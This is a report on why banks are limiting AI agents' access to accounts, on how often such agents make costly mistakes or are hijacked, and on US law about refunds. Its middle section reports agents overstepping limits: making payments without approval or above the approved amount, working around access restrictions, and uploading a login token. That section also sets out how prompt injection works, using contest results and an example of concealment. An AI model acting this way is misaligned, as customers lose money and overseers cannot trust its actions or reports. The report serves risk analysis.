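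A better test is how a bank treats transfers between a customer's own accounts at different banks. These are usually less risky than payments to strangers, although a thief can sometimes open an account in the victim's name. A bank worried only about fraud might let agents make such transfers first. None of the restrictions Albu and PYMNTS describe makes this exception, which gives the critics some support. But a bank that can't reliably identify an agent may not want to let it move money anywhere.

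The deposit explanation fits the new liability terms less well. Moving savings from an account that pays 0.1 percent to an insured account that pays 4 percent causes the customer no loss, so a clause about who bears losses does little to prevent such transfers unless it scares customers away from agents altogether. Wells Fargo also fits the critics' argument poorly, because it is one of the three banks in Apollo's calculation but its terms allow outside agents.

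Banks could also compete for the money. According to Albu, a senior partner at the consulting firm Simon-Kucher told the Financial Times that banks would have to give customers reasons to keep savings with them, such as loyalty programs tied to the interest rates on their loans. JPMorgan is building a tool called Smart Cash, which PYMNTS describes as a sweep, an automatic transfer of idle cash into an account or fund that pays more. If the money stays with JPMorgan, the bank would earn a smaller margin on it but keep the customer.

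### The banks' own assistants

Another possible motive, according to Smart Cash, is that banks want customers to use the banks' own software instead of someone else's. Schwab is rolling out its own assistant, Charley. Wells Fargo (2026) announced in March that its assistant, Fargo, had reached a billion interactions in less than three years. Fargo helps customers send money through the payment service Zelle, pay bills and look up their spending.

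The billion interactions average only about 30 over almost three years for each of the 33 million active mobile users Wells Fargo had in February, and looking up a routing number could count as one. Still, Fargo is a product that Wells Fargo has a reason to protect.

Daniela Hawkins, a partner at the consulting firm Capco, warned in American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* that customers may get used to opening their AI agent instead of their bank's app. The bank would still hold the money, but it would have fewer chances to offer a credit card or a mortgage. An agent could also compare the bank's offer with every competitor's before the customer sees it.

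Open Banker argues that AI agents threaten banks more than earlier financial apps did. Those apps took customer data but left the bank with the checking account and the main customer relationship. Banks responded with the data-sharing network Akoya, a shared standard for exchanging data, and lobbying and lawsuits over a federal data-sharing rule. This history makes it reasonable to suspect that competition also plays a part in their response to agents.

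Banks have some customers' trust to build on. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* describes a survey in which nearly one in five shoppers who were open to using generative AI said they would most trust an autonomous agent from a card issuer such as Chase or Bank of America. Slightly more than one in four preferred one from their digital wallet provider. Keeping outside agents away would give banks time to improve their own before customers settle on another company's.

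But the banks' wish to promote their own assistants is hard to separate from concern about safety. A bank runs its own assistant, can record what it does and can switch it off, so the bank has good reason to trust it more than an outside agent. Either motive could explain why Citi exempted its own agents from the new terms. Wells Fargo has had its assistant, Fargo, since 2023, but wrote its rules on outside agents only after Muse appeared. If the wish to promote Fargo influenced those rules, it was probably because Fargo now had a serious competitor.

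### Setting rules before agents are common

Most people were not yet using agents to spend money when the banks acted. Bain's *How card issuers and banks can avoid being shut out* describes most AI use in shopping as research and comparison, and Mastercard found that one in ten consumers would let an agent complete a purchase by itself. PYMNTS reports that 37 percent of AI power users already treat AI as their main tool for managing their finances and banking, but someone can do that without giving an agent a password, for example by asking a chatbot how to pay off a loan.

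Banks have good reasons to rewrite their contracts early, even for so few people and even if agents turn out to be fairly safe. New terms usually don't cover earlier losses, so a bank that waits until there are many losses has acted too late. It also has to take access away from people who have come to rely on it, which is harder than refusing it at the start.

Early rules can help customers too. Someone who learns in November that their bank won't accept responsibility for an agent can refuse to give it a password, or limit it to an account with little money, before they suffer a loss.

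The timing also favors the banks. They wrote the terms before there was any public record of how often agents cause losses, so customers had no figures for judging whether the terms were fair. Most of those customers didn't have an agent, so they had little reason to read the terms.

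## How often do AI agents make costly mistakes or get hijacked?

There are no good public figures on how often agents lose customers' money, so the best evidence comes from tests in simulated banks, shops and inboxes. In tests published in 2026, leading models still made many mistakes in complicated banking work. Attackers succeeded much less often, at least against the best-protected models.

An agent asked to pay this month's electric bill could cost the customer money in several ways. It might misread the request or the bill and pay the wrong amount. It might do more than it was asked, such as also paying off a credit card. A fake notice might trick it into paying a criminal, an attack called prompt injection. Or it might leak the customer's login details, letting a thief empty the account later. These failures have different causes, so an agent that rarely falls for fake notices may still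 get amounts wrong.

### Misreading instructions and records

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Grok 4.7) on 50 tasks in two simulated banks. The agents worked for bank employees rather than customers, on tasks such as paying off loans and reconciling returned payments. In half of the tasks, a simulated colleague supplied information, approved requests and sometimes changed the instructions. Each model tried each task eight times, for a total of 1,600 attempts.

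The agents met every requirement in 34 to 55 percent of attempts, depending on the model and the type of task. An agent could fail by leaving out a required record, so a failed attempt doesn't necessarily mean a payment went wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models tested, did much of the grading, but Opus 5.5 agreed with it about 98 percent of the time on whether an attempt had fully succeeded.

But some of the payments went wrong in ways a customer might not notice. In one task, the agent had to credit a customer for two returns and charge the processing fees. All four models tended to subtract the fees from the credits and then charge them again. They did this in 27 of 32 attempts, and in 23 of those the customer ended up $344.20 short.

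Another task was to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners, taking into account other assets they had received. Opus and Sol got it right every time. Gemini got it wrong in all eight attempts and Grok in seven, always by paying one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. The payments still added up to $40,000, so someone who checked only the total would have missed the mistake.

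The models were also inconsistent. Grok completed 22 of the 25 tasks involving a simulated colleague at least once in eight attempts, but it didn't complete any of them all eight times. Seeing an agent pay the bills correctly in January is therefore only limited evidence that it will do so again in February. Still, paying a household bill is much simpler than settling a business loan, so agents probably make far fewer mistakes with it.

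Shopping mistakes are harder to count because there is often no right answer to which laptop to buy. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) therefore uses randomized experiments in a mock online store to study how agents' choices change, rather than scoring them against an answer key. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which buyers' agents deal with businesses' agents, partly to study how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation. An agent manipulated by a seller may buy something worse than the customer would have chosen, but the customer would have trouble calling the purchase an error if it was within budget and the right kind of product.

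### Exceeding instructions

Rupawalla also checked whether agents waited for permission. In nine tasks, the agent had to request approval for a specific action and amount before moving money. Agents took the action in 255 attempts and broke the approval rule in 41 of them (16 percent). Gemini broke it in 17 of 64 attempts, Sol in 13 of 63, Opus in 11 of 61 and Grok in none of 67.

Most of the 41 violations were payments without any prior approval. Five exceeded the approved amount, and another five were only $20.47 below it, which would hardly bother most customers. In one of the worse cases, Gemini had permission to transfer $43,650 but transferred $51,800, even after reading that its revised request was still pending.

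Grok had a clean record on approvals, but it still sometimes guessed what a customer wanted. In one task, a customer asked to keep some of the money from a truck sale for payroll and use the rest to pay down a credit line, but didn't say how much to keep. In one attempt, Grok asked for the amount and waited for the answer, which was $6,000. In another, it noted that it had no figure, put all $10,105.91 in the operating account and offered to change this later.

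Agents also exceed their tasks outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. They happened during its own testing and internal work, so they don't show how often a customer's agent would do something similar.

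A company's instructions to its agent can also affect how readily the agent acts without asking. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of when a shopping agent may buy something on its own, includes a test prompt that says the user wants a completed purchase and no interruptions unless they are truly necessary. An agent with such instructions has less reason to check a doubtful purchase with the customer, who may never see them.

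### How prompt injection works

An AI model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page or email as text, and it can't always distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting malicious instructions in the page or email. Unlike an ordinary scam, it doesn't have to fool the customer.

Companies can't solve this by having agents ignore everything in the files they read. AgentDojo, a set of agent tests from 2024, included banking tasks such as paying a bill saved in a file and adjusting a rent payment after a landlord's notice. *AutoDojo* (2026), a later set of tests for defenses, classifies both as requests that leave out some details. The agent has to get the amount or the recipient from the document while avoiding being misled by a forged one.

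The largest public test of these attacks is a recurring competition run by the security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one round, which the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers supported. In that round, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. Some of the simulated agents used software tools for jobs such as finance and online shopping, while others wrote code or operated a computer through its screen.

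In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message didn't reveal it. In one example, a user asked for a summary of urgent emails. Text in a marketing email made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. An agent could likewise tell a banking customer that a bill was paid, and the customer might have no reason to check who received the money.

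The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3 percent of attempts. Their success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

The rules favored the attackers, who could read the conversation in advance and knew which action to trigger. A criminal who plants text on a website usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen in real life. Gray Swan had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection, and the harms attackers try to cause include unintended financial transactions.

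*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) found a lower rate in a test limited to payments. It replayed human-written attacks against a simulated bank's payment agent. When the model was the only safeguard, money went to a forbidden recipient in 140 of 76,842 runs, or about 0.18 percent.

### The latest rates for browser agents

Browser agents matter most to banks because they can work in a session where the customer has already signed in. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on them. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's July 2026 tests of Claude Opus 5, attacks on browser agents failed in all 129 scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, attackers given 15 tries succeeded 2.0 percent of the time, down from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

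This was a big improvement. In June, VentureBeat had reported that attackers hijacked Opus 4.8's browser agent about 31 percent of the time before safeguards took effect. The two browser results may not be directly comparable, because safeguards around a model can block attacks that the model alone would miss. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test it included. It also found that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

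Even zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios can't rule out a small risk. If the scenarios were a random sample of the attacks that agents face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. But they weren't a random sample, and criminals will look for attacks that the testers didn't think of.

How often attacks succeed also depends heavily on the number of tries and the setting. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface in February 2026, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, VentureBeat reports. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. The same model resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment.

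In its safety overview, OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely worked when typed directly into the chat but succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content. An agent that reads bills and web pages is exposed to this second kind of attack. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely to disappear soon, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

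Google had published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3 when VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in June. None of the rates above is for Meta's Muse, the agent Schwab was blocking.

### Leaking login details

There is much less evidence on how often agents leak passwords. Penligent, a security company, cites an incident disclosed by Anthropic in which a coding agent uploaded a login token to an internal computing cluster. The agent had done more than its user intended, and nobody had attacked it.

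Attackers can also make agents reveal private information. In February 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that prompt injection could make Perplexity's Comet browser leak a user's Gmail messages, according to Professor R, a site that publishes AI briefings. Email access can be nearly as useful to a thief as a password, because some companies email login codes and password-reset links. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan contest in which an AI assistant disclosed another patient's medical records.

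These examples show that leaks are possible but not how common they are. Tests usually end with the agent's session, so they can miss a thief using a stolen password months later. Prompt injection tests also don't measure the risk of a break-in at the AI company's own servers.

### What a small error rate adds up to

Even a low error rate can matter to someone who uses an agent all year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent gets one transfer in 1,000 wrong and makes 20 transfers a month, or 240 a year. The chance that any one transfer goes right is 0.999, so the chance that all 240 go right is 0.999^240, or about 79 percent. The chance of at least one bad transfer is what remains:

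1 − 0.999^240 ≈ 21 percent

The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, and for a customer whose agent makes only five transfers a month.

| Illustrative error rate | Chance of a bad transfer in a year, at 5 a month | Chance of a bad transfer in a year, at 20 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 45% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.8% | 21% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.06% | 0.24% |

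An error rate that looks acceptable to a customer can worry a bank. At one error in 10,000 transfers, most customers could use an agent for years without trouble. But a bank with a million such customers, each making 20 transfers a month, could expect nearly 24,000 of them to have at least one bad transfer in a year.

The calculation leaves out the size of the loss. If bad transfers happened once in 1,000 and cost an average of $200 each, the customer with 240 transfers would lose an average of about $48 a year. Most people would lose nothing in a given year, but a few might lose as much as a month's rent.

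It also assumes that errors are independent, which Rupawalla's results give reason to doubt. Gemini made the same mistake in dividing the partners' cash in all eight attempts. An agent that misreads one landlord's invoices might overpay the rent every month until someone notices. For the same overall error rate, repeated mistakes like this would affect fewer customers but cost each of them more.

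### Why test rates don't predict losses

None of the published test rates can directly replace the one-in-1,000 figure. A prompt injection test measures how often an attack works once it reaches the agent. For a customer to lose money, the agent must also encounter an attack, and the payment must pass the bank's checks and not be returned.

Suppose an agent encounters an attack in one task out of 10,000, 2 percent of attacks succeed, and the bank stops or recovers half of the resulting payments. The customer would then lose money in one task out of a million. At 240 tasks per customer a year, about one customer in 4,200 would lose money each year. If attacks were 100 times as common, about one in 42 would. Only the 2 percent success rate resembles a published figure, and nobody knows how often agents encounter attacks aimed at bank accounts.

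That number could also change quickly. Criminals have little reason to attack agents that few people use, but they will have more reason if agents become common. A single message planted on a web page can reach every agent that reads the page, and some of those agents will run on older or cheaper models than the best-scoring ones.

Test rates for ordinary mistakes have different problems. Bank-World's tasks are harder than most household payments, and its agents worked without a customer checking the results. Some mistakes are also easier for a customer to undo than others. An overpayment to the electric company is easier to recover than a payment to a thief, because the company will usually credit it to the next bill.

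Asking the customer to approve each payment should prevent some losses, but people get used to clicking yes. Penligent, citing Anthropic, reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 percent of permission requests. Many of those requests were presumably fine, so the figure doesn't show how many bad ones people would catch. People may also take more care over a $2,000 payment than over a code change.

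### Customers who have lost money

Few, if any, public cases identify a bank customer who lost money because an outside agent made a mistake or was hijacked, but consumer advice has begun to appear. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls the legal protections murky when an AI purchase goes wrong.

The lack of cases is some evidence that large losses were still rare in autumn 2026, when few people let agents handle their money, but it is weak evidence that agents are safe. If an agent wrongly reports that it paid a bill, a customer who believes the report won't dispute the payment, at least until the company they owe sends a reminder. Even then, a bank that sees a correct password and a normal-looking transfer may record the loss as the customer's mistake or an ordinary scam, and never learn that an agent was involved.

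## When does US law make a bank refund a transfer?

Federal law requires banks to refund only some lost payments, so it matters whether a bank records a loss as a theft, a scam or the customer's own mistake. The main law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which Congress passed in 1978 to protect people who move money electronically. Regulation E turns the Act into detailed rules for banks. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, maintains the regulation and an official commentary on how to apply it.

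The rules cover debit card purchases, ATM withdrawals, direct debits and person-to-person payments, if the money moves electronically to or from a personal account. They weren't written with AI agents in mind, and many of the examples in the commentary are about a thief with someone else's debit card.

### Which transfers count as unauthorized

A bank's duty to refund stolen money depends on whether the transfer was unauthorized. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines an unauthorized transfer as one that someone other than the customer started without actual authority and that gave the customer no benefit. A thief's purchase of a television with a stolen debit card clearly meets this definition. If a relative secretly used the card to pay the customer's overdue electric bill, the bank could object that the customer had benefited.

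Regulation E defines an "access device" as a card, code or other means of access that a customer can use to start electronic transfers, so the thief doesn't need a physical card. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* gives debit cards, PINs and telephone banking codes as examples. A password for online banking serves the same purpose.

How a thief got a customer's login details usually doesn't affect whether a transfer counts as unauthorized. Suppose a criminal phones a customer, pretends to be from the bank, gets them to read out a login code and uses it to send money. The CFPB treats that transfer as unauthorized because a customer who is tricked into revealing a code doesn't count as having given the criminal access. It takes the same view when a customer shares login details with a lender and a hacker steals them from the lender's computers.

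If the caller instead persuades the customer to send the money, perhaps to a "safe account" that belongs to the criminal, the transfer falls outside the definition because the customer started it, even though the lie and the loss may be the same. The commentary does protect a customer who is forced to withdraw cash at an ATM.

Regulation E's definition of an unauthorized transfer also excludes transfers that the customer makes with fraudulent intent. Transfers by someone the customer gave access to are excluded until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The definition excludes transfers by a bank employee as well, but the customer isn't liable for those that are erroneous or fraudulent.

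Banks must also correct their own errors. Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* and the provision that follows it, a bank is generally liable for the damage if a customer properly orders a transfer and the bank sends the wrong amount. If a customer orders a $200 payment and the bank sends $2,000, the customer can get the extra $1,800 back. But a customer who types $2,000 by mistake probably can't, because the bank carried out the order it received.

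### How much of the loss the customer bears

If a thief uses a stolen card or password, the customer's share depends on how soon they report it. Under the regulation's text, in eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, a customer can lose:

- up to $50, if they tell the bank within two business days of learning about the loss or theft
- up to $500, if they take longer than that
- an unlimited amount from transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorized transfer, if they still haven't reported it

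Congress set the $50 and $500 limits in 1978 and has never raised them.

The two business days begin after the customer learns of the theft, so someone who doesn't know that a thief has copied their password can't miss this deadline. The day the customer finds out doesn't count, and neither do days when the bank is closed for most of its work. The 60 days begin when the bank sends the statement, whether or not the customer reads it. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, a statement that shows the theft may help the bank argue that the customer knew about it, but it isn't conclusive.

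A customer's carelessness doesn't increase their share of the loss. The commentary gives the example of someone who writes a PIN on their debit card. That person has the same liability limits as a customer who memorized the PIN, and the same logic should protect someone with a weak password.

A customer can report a theft in person, by phone or in writing, and a letter counts from the day they mail it. They don't need to know the account number if the bank can identify the account another way. Someone else can report it for them, but the bank may ask for proof that this person is acting on the customer's behalf. The bank must allow extra time if something like a hospital stay or a long trip caused the delay.

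A thief can take money without a card or password, for example by using the account and routing numbers from a paper check to set up a direct debit. The customer is not liable if they report the theft within 60 days of the statement. If they report it later, they can be liable for transfers made after the 60 days that an earlier report would have stopped.

State law or the bank's contract can reduce the customer's share. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard generally promise zero liability for unauthorized debit card purchases, with some exceptions (Benton 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). If the account agreement includes that promise, the bank can't charge the customer even $50 for a covered purchase.

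### Example: a stolen password

Suppose a customer learns on day 0 that a thief has stolen their online banking password. The thief sends himself $300 on day 1 and $1,200 on day 4. Days 1 and 2 are business days, so the customer has until the end of day 2 to tell the bank and qualify for the $50 limit.

If the customer tells the bank on day 2, they lose $50 of the first $300 and the bank refunds the other $250. If the bank then fails to block the thief and the $1,200 leaves the account on day 4, the bank bears that entire loss, because the customer had already reported the theft.

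If the customer waits until day 5, the calculation has two parts. The customer bears up to $50 of the money taken by the end of day 2, plus the money taken between then and the report, with a limit of $500 on the total:

$50 + $1,200 = $1,250, which the limit reduces to $500

| When the customer tells the bank | Share of the $300 | Share of the $1,200 | Customer's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | $50 | $0 | $50 |
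| Day 5 | $50 | $450 | $500 |

Three days' delay therefore costs the customer $450, and the bank bears the other $1,000.

The bank can charge the extra $450 only if it shows that a report by day 2 would have prevented the second theft. A bank that freezes an account as soon as the customer calls should be able to show this easily, but one that takes a week to block a stolen password would have trouble, and the customer might then owe only $50.

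A weekend can also change the result. If day 0 is a Friday and the bank doesn't count Saturday or Sunday as a business day, the two business days are Monday and Tuesday, days 3 and 4. A customer who calls on Wednesday, day 5, has reported late but still owes only $50, because both thefts happened before the deadline.

The customer can lose much more by ignoring the statement. Suppose the bank sends a statement on day 20 that shows both thefts, the 60 days to report them end on day 80, and the thief takes another $2,000 on day 85. If the customer first calls on day 86, they could bear all of the $2,000 as well as the earlier $500, for a total of $2,500. The bank would again have to show that a report before the deadline would have prevented the last theft.

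### What the bank has to prove

In a lawsuit over a disputed transfer, the U.S. Code requires the bank to prove that the transfer was authorized. If it can't, it must show that it met the conditions for charging the customer part of the loss. One condition is that it had already told the customer about their possible liability, how to report a theft and which days count as business days.

This rule can decide a dispute, because a thief's login looks much like the customer's own. If the Act covers a transfer, JPMorgan's clause on the accuracy of its records shouldn't relieve the bank of its burden of proof, especially since a record of an order doesn't prove who had authority to give it.

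The bank also bears the burden of proof when it investigates a claim, as Benton explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025). If the bank can't establish that the customer authorized the transfer, it must treat the transfer as unauthorized and refund the money, minus any share of the loss the customer owes.

### How quickly the bank must investigate

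The bank must start investigating promptly, even if the customer has only reported the error by phone. It can ask for a signed statement, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.11 Procedures for Resolving Errors* forbids it to wait for one before starting or finishing the investigation. It also can't require the customer to complain to the merchant or file a police report first.

A bank normally has 10 business days to investigate a disputed transfer. If it needs longer, it can take up to 45 calendar days from the customer's report, but it must usually return the disputed money to the account in the meantime. It may hold back up to $50 if it has a reasonable basis for believing that an unauthorized transfer took place, and the customer can spend the rest.

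The limit is 90 days for debit card purchases at a merchant, transfers started outside the US, and transfers within 30 days of the first deposit into a new account. For new accounts, the initial 10 business days also become 20. The bank can skip the temporary refund if it asks the customer to confirm a phone call in writing and doesn't get the confirmation within 10 business days.

The bank's investigation must be reasonable. Besides the payment order, the bank may have to review the customer's earlier transactions and how far the recipient is from where the customer usually spends money. The CFPB found that one institution broke this rule by rejecting claims simply because customers had bought from the same merchant before, without considering the other information they gave.

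If the bank finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. If it rejects the claim, it must explain why in writing and provide the documents it relied on if the customer asks for them. The customer can then check whether the bank found any evidence beyond a successful login.

Under the U.S. Code's *Error resolution*, a bank may have to pay triple damages in court if it knowingly and willfully rejects a claim when the evidence gives it no reasonable basis to do so. It may also have to pay them if it doesn't make the temporary refund in time and either fails to investigate in good faith or has no reasonable basis for thinking the account was correct.

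A customer who reports a transfer more than 60 days after the statement loses the right to this investigation timetable. The bank must still apply the limits on liability, so a customer who finds one old unauthorized debit may be entitled to a refund of most or all of it.

### Why a contract cannot remove these rights

The account terms can't override these protections. The U.S. Code's *Waiver of rights* (2024) bars any agreement between a consumer and anyone else from waiving a right that the Act gives the consumer. An agreement can give the customer more protection than the Act does, and a customer can give up a claim when settling a dispute. But a bank's terms can't make customers bear the first $1,000 of every theft, even if the customers accept those terms.

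The CFPB also treats an attempt to restrict these rights by contract as itself a violation of the Act. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan reduce their risk of such a violation by making their terms on AI agents subject to applicable law.

However, the ban on waivers protects only the rights in the Act. If a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized, the $50 and $500 limits don't apply, so the customer has no right to them to waive. The Act therefore wouldn't stop a bank from enforcing a clause that makes customers pay for their own typing mistakes.

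### How the kind of payment changes the answer

The same theft can cost the customer $50 or $1,500, depending on how the thief takes the money. The table uses the earlier example, in which a thief takes $300 and then $1,200 and the customer reports the theft on day 5. The credit card row assumes the thief stole a card number instead of a password.

| How the thief took the $1,500 | Main law | Most the customer could bear |
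|---|---|---|
| Ordinary electronic transfers from a personal account | Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E | $500 |
| Credit card purchases | Truth in Lending Act | $50 |
| Wire transfers from a personal account | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code; courts disagree about whether Regulation E also applies | $1,500, or $500 if Regulation E applies |
| Electronic transfers from a business account | Account terms and Article 4A | $1,500 |

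Credit cards have the simplest limit. The Truth in Lending Act caps the customer's share of unauthorized purchases at $50, and the cap doesn't rise to $500 if they are slow to report the theft. The *Chargeback Rules Knowledge Guide* from Chargebacks911, a company that helps merchants handle payment disputes, notes that a thief with a credit card spends the bank's money, whereas a debit card customer loses their own and may be short of cash until the bank puts it back.

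Credit card customers can also dispute some purchases they made themselves. If a laptop never arrives or isn't what the seller agreed to supply, the customer can dispute the charge as a billing error. Under the CFPB's credit card rules, they don't have to contact the seller first. Regulation E's list of errors doesn't include goods that fail to arrive, so a debit card customer with the same problem may have to rely on the seller or the card network's rules.

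Wires have traditionally had much weaker protection. Banks send these payments to each other over a dedicated network, often for large sums such as a house deposit. Article 4A, part of the commercial code that states have adopted, governs them. According to Mayer Brown's *Second Circuit Poised to Rule on What Law Applies to Consumer Wire Fraud* (2025), Article 4A's main test for a disputed wire is whether the bank had a commercially reasonable security procedure and followed it in good faith.

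If the bank passes that test, the order can bind the customer even though a thief sent it. Suppose the bank and the customer have agreed that a password and a one-time code are enough to approve a wire. A thief who gets both can wire out $20,000, and the customer may have to bear the whole loss, even after calling the bank within an hour of discovering the theft, because Article 4A has nothing like the $50 limit. The bank and the customer would then dispute whether the password and code were a reasonable check, and whether the bank carried it out.

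Regulation E gives customers time to dispute a payment and get it back, while Article 4A is designed for speed and certainty. A seller who hands over a house after receiving a wire needs to know that nobody will reverse it a month later. That design makes more sense for a sale that lawyers have prepared for weeks than for a wire that a thief can order from a phone.

### New York's case against Citibank

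New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is trying to bring online consumer wires under the stronger federal rules. She sued Citibank after thieves allegedly used wires to take money from several customers' accounts. According to Morrison Foerster's *CFPB Reverses Course, Withdrawing “Unprecedented” EFTA Interpretation*, she alleges that the bank required affidavits from customers before investigating and failed to refund them, even temporarily. Regulation E forbids a bank to delay an investigation for a signed statement, so if it applies, the alleged affidavit requirement alone could put Citibank in violation.

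The Act excludes certain transfers that banks make by wire, and New York and Citibank disagree about how much of an online wire transaction the exclusion covers. New York divides the transaction into two steps. First, the customer orders the payment on the bank's website or app and the bank takes the money from their account. Then the bank sends the money to another bank. New York argues that only the second step is a wire, so Regulation E still covers the first. Citibank argues that the whole transaction is a single wire, so the exclusion covers all of it.

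New York's reading has some support in the text, because the exclusion focuses on transfers that financial institutions make over wire services. The CFPB took the same position in court in 2024 (CFPB, *New York v. Citibank, N.A.*) but withdrew it in 2025. Citibank can point to decades in which courts and regulators left consumer wires to Article 4A. Its reading also avoids the awkward result of making a bank refund the customer for the first step even though the second is final.

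In January 2025, Judge J. Paul Oetken of the federal district court in Manhattan largely accepted New York's reading and let the claims under the Act go ahead. He did not decide whether Citibank had broken the law. The court then paused the case so that Citibank could appeal, and on September 17, 2025, the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed to hear the appeal, according to Orrick's *Second Circuit to review whether EFTA covers online wire transfers* (2025).

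The appeals court heard arguments on April 6, 2026. Perera (2026) wrote in *Citi Tells 2nd Circ. EFTA Exempts Wire Transfers 'End-To-End'* that the judges "seemed responsive" to Citibank's position. However, judges' questions don't always predict their decision. The court hadn't ruled by May 4, when Cozen O'Connor wrote in *Second Circuit Decision Pending* (2026) that it expected a decision later in the year. There seem to be no reports of a ruling since then.

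A decision would bind federal trial courts only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, but other courts would probably consider it. Cozen O'Connor reports that some courts have followed Oetken, while others, including courts in California, have held that only Article 4A applies to consumer wires. Until higher courts settle the question, customers with similar losses from similar thefts may get different rulings depending on where they sue.

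### Business accounts

Regulation E covers only accounts set up primarily for personal, family or household purposes. A business customer therefore doesn't get its $50 or $500 limits on liability, or its right to a temporary refund. If a thief steals the password to a bakery's account, the owner has to rely mainly on the account terms and Article 4A. The Act's ban on waivers doesn't apply either, so the bank can write much more protection for itself into those terms.

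Whether Regulation E protects an account depends on the account's purpose, regardless of the size of the business. Someone who opened a personal account for household spending and occasionally receives a client's payment there is probably still protected, because household use remains the main purpose.

Some personal savings also fall outside the regulation. The CFPB's commentary exempts individual retirement accounts because it treats them as held under a trust agreement. A customer who uses one password for a checking account and a retirement account at the same institution could have Regulation E's protection only for the checking account, though the retirement account may hold far more money.

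## Who bears the loss when an agent made the transfer?

Regulation E protects customers when a thief steals their password, but protects them much less when they willingly hand it over, as they do when they type it into an AI agent's app. Whether a bank must refund an agent's bad payment depends mainly on one exception in the regulation, which no court has yet applied to an AI agent.

### The exception for people the customer let in

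A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave account access to the person who made it. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* describes this person as "a person who was furnished the access device to the consumer's account". The exception lasts until the customer tells the bank that transfers by that person "are no longer authorized".

Under the CFPB's official commentary, if a customer gives a family member or co-worker a card and permission to use it, and that person "exceeds the authority given", the customer is "fully liable for the transfers".

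Suppose a man gives his nephew a debit card to buy $60 of groceries, and the nephew also withdraws $600. The bank does not have to refund the $600, even though the man never agreed to the withdrawal. If he had already told the bank that his nephew could no longer use the card, the withdrawal would have been unauthorized and the bank would have had to refund it.

The CFPB can't abolish the exception by rewriting its regulation, because the exception is also in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. National Law Review's *Fraud Exception to Unauthorized Electronic Transfers Under the Electronic Funds Transfer Act* quotes the Act, which excludes transfers by someone the customer "furnished with the card, code, or other means of access".

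Wells Fargo's May agreement expressly counted a username and password as an access device. A customer who types them into an agent's app has given them to someone, and the legal dispute is over who received them.

Under the exception, a customer can shift later losses to the bank by notifying it, and Colliander gives this as the reason revocation is so central to Wells Fargo's terms. Those terms go further than the regulation, which requires the customer to notify the bank but not to cancel with the AI company first or keep proof of the cancellation.

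Under eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, customers have given notice of a theft once they take the steps reasonably necessary to inform the bank, even if the right employee never gets the message. This rule is in the section on liability limits, not in the exception, but a court would probably take a similar approach to a message withdrawing someone's permission to make transfers.

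### Is an AI agent a "person"?

The exception applies only to a "person", which the regulation defines as a human being or an organization, such as a corporation or partnership. Software is neither, but the company that runs it is usually an organization.

A customer might therefore argue that the exception can't apply to an AI agent. This could backfire, because the definition of an unauthorized transfer also requires that a person other than the customer started it. If the agent is only software and nobody else was involved, the customer made the payment with a tool. A mistake by the tool would then be like a typing mistake, and the bank would owe nothing.

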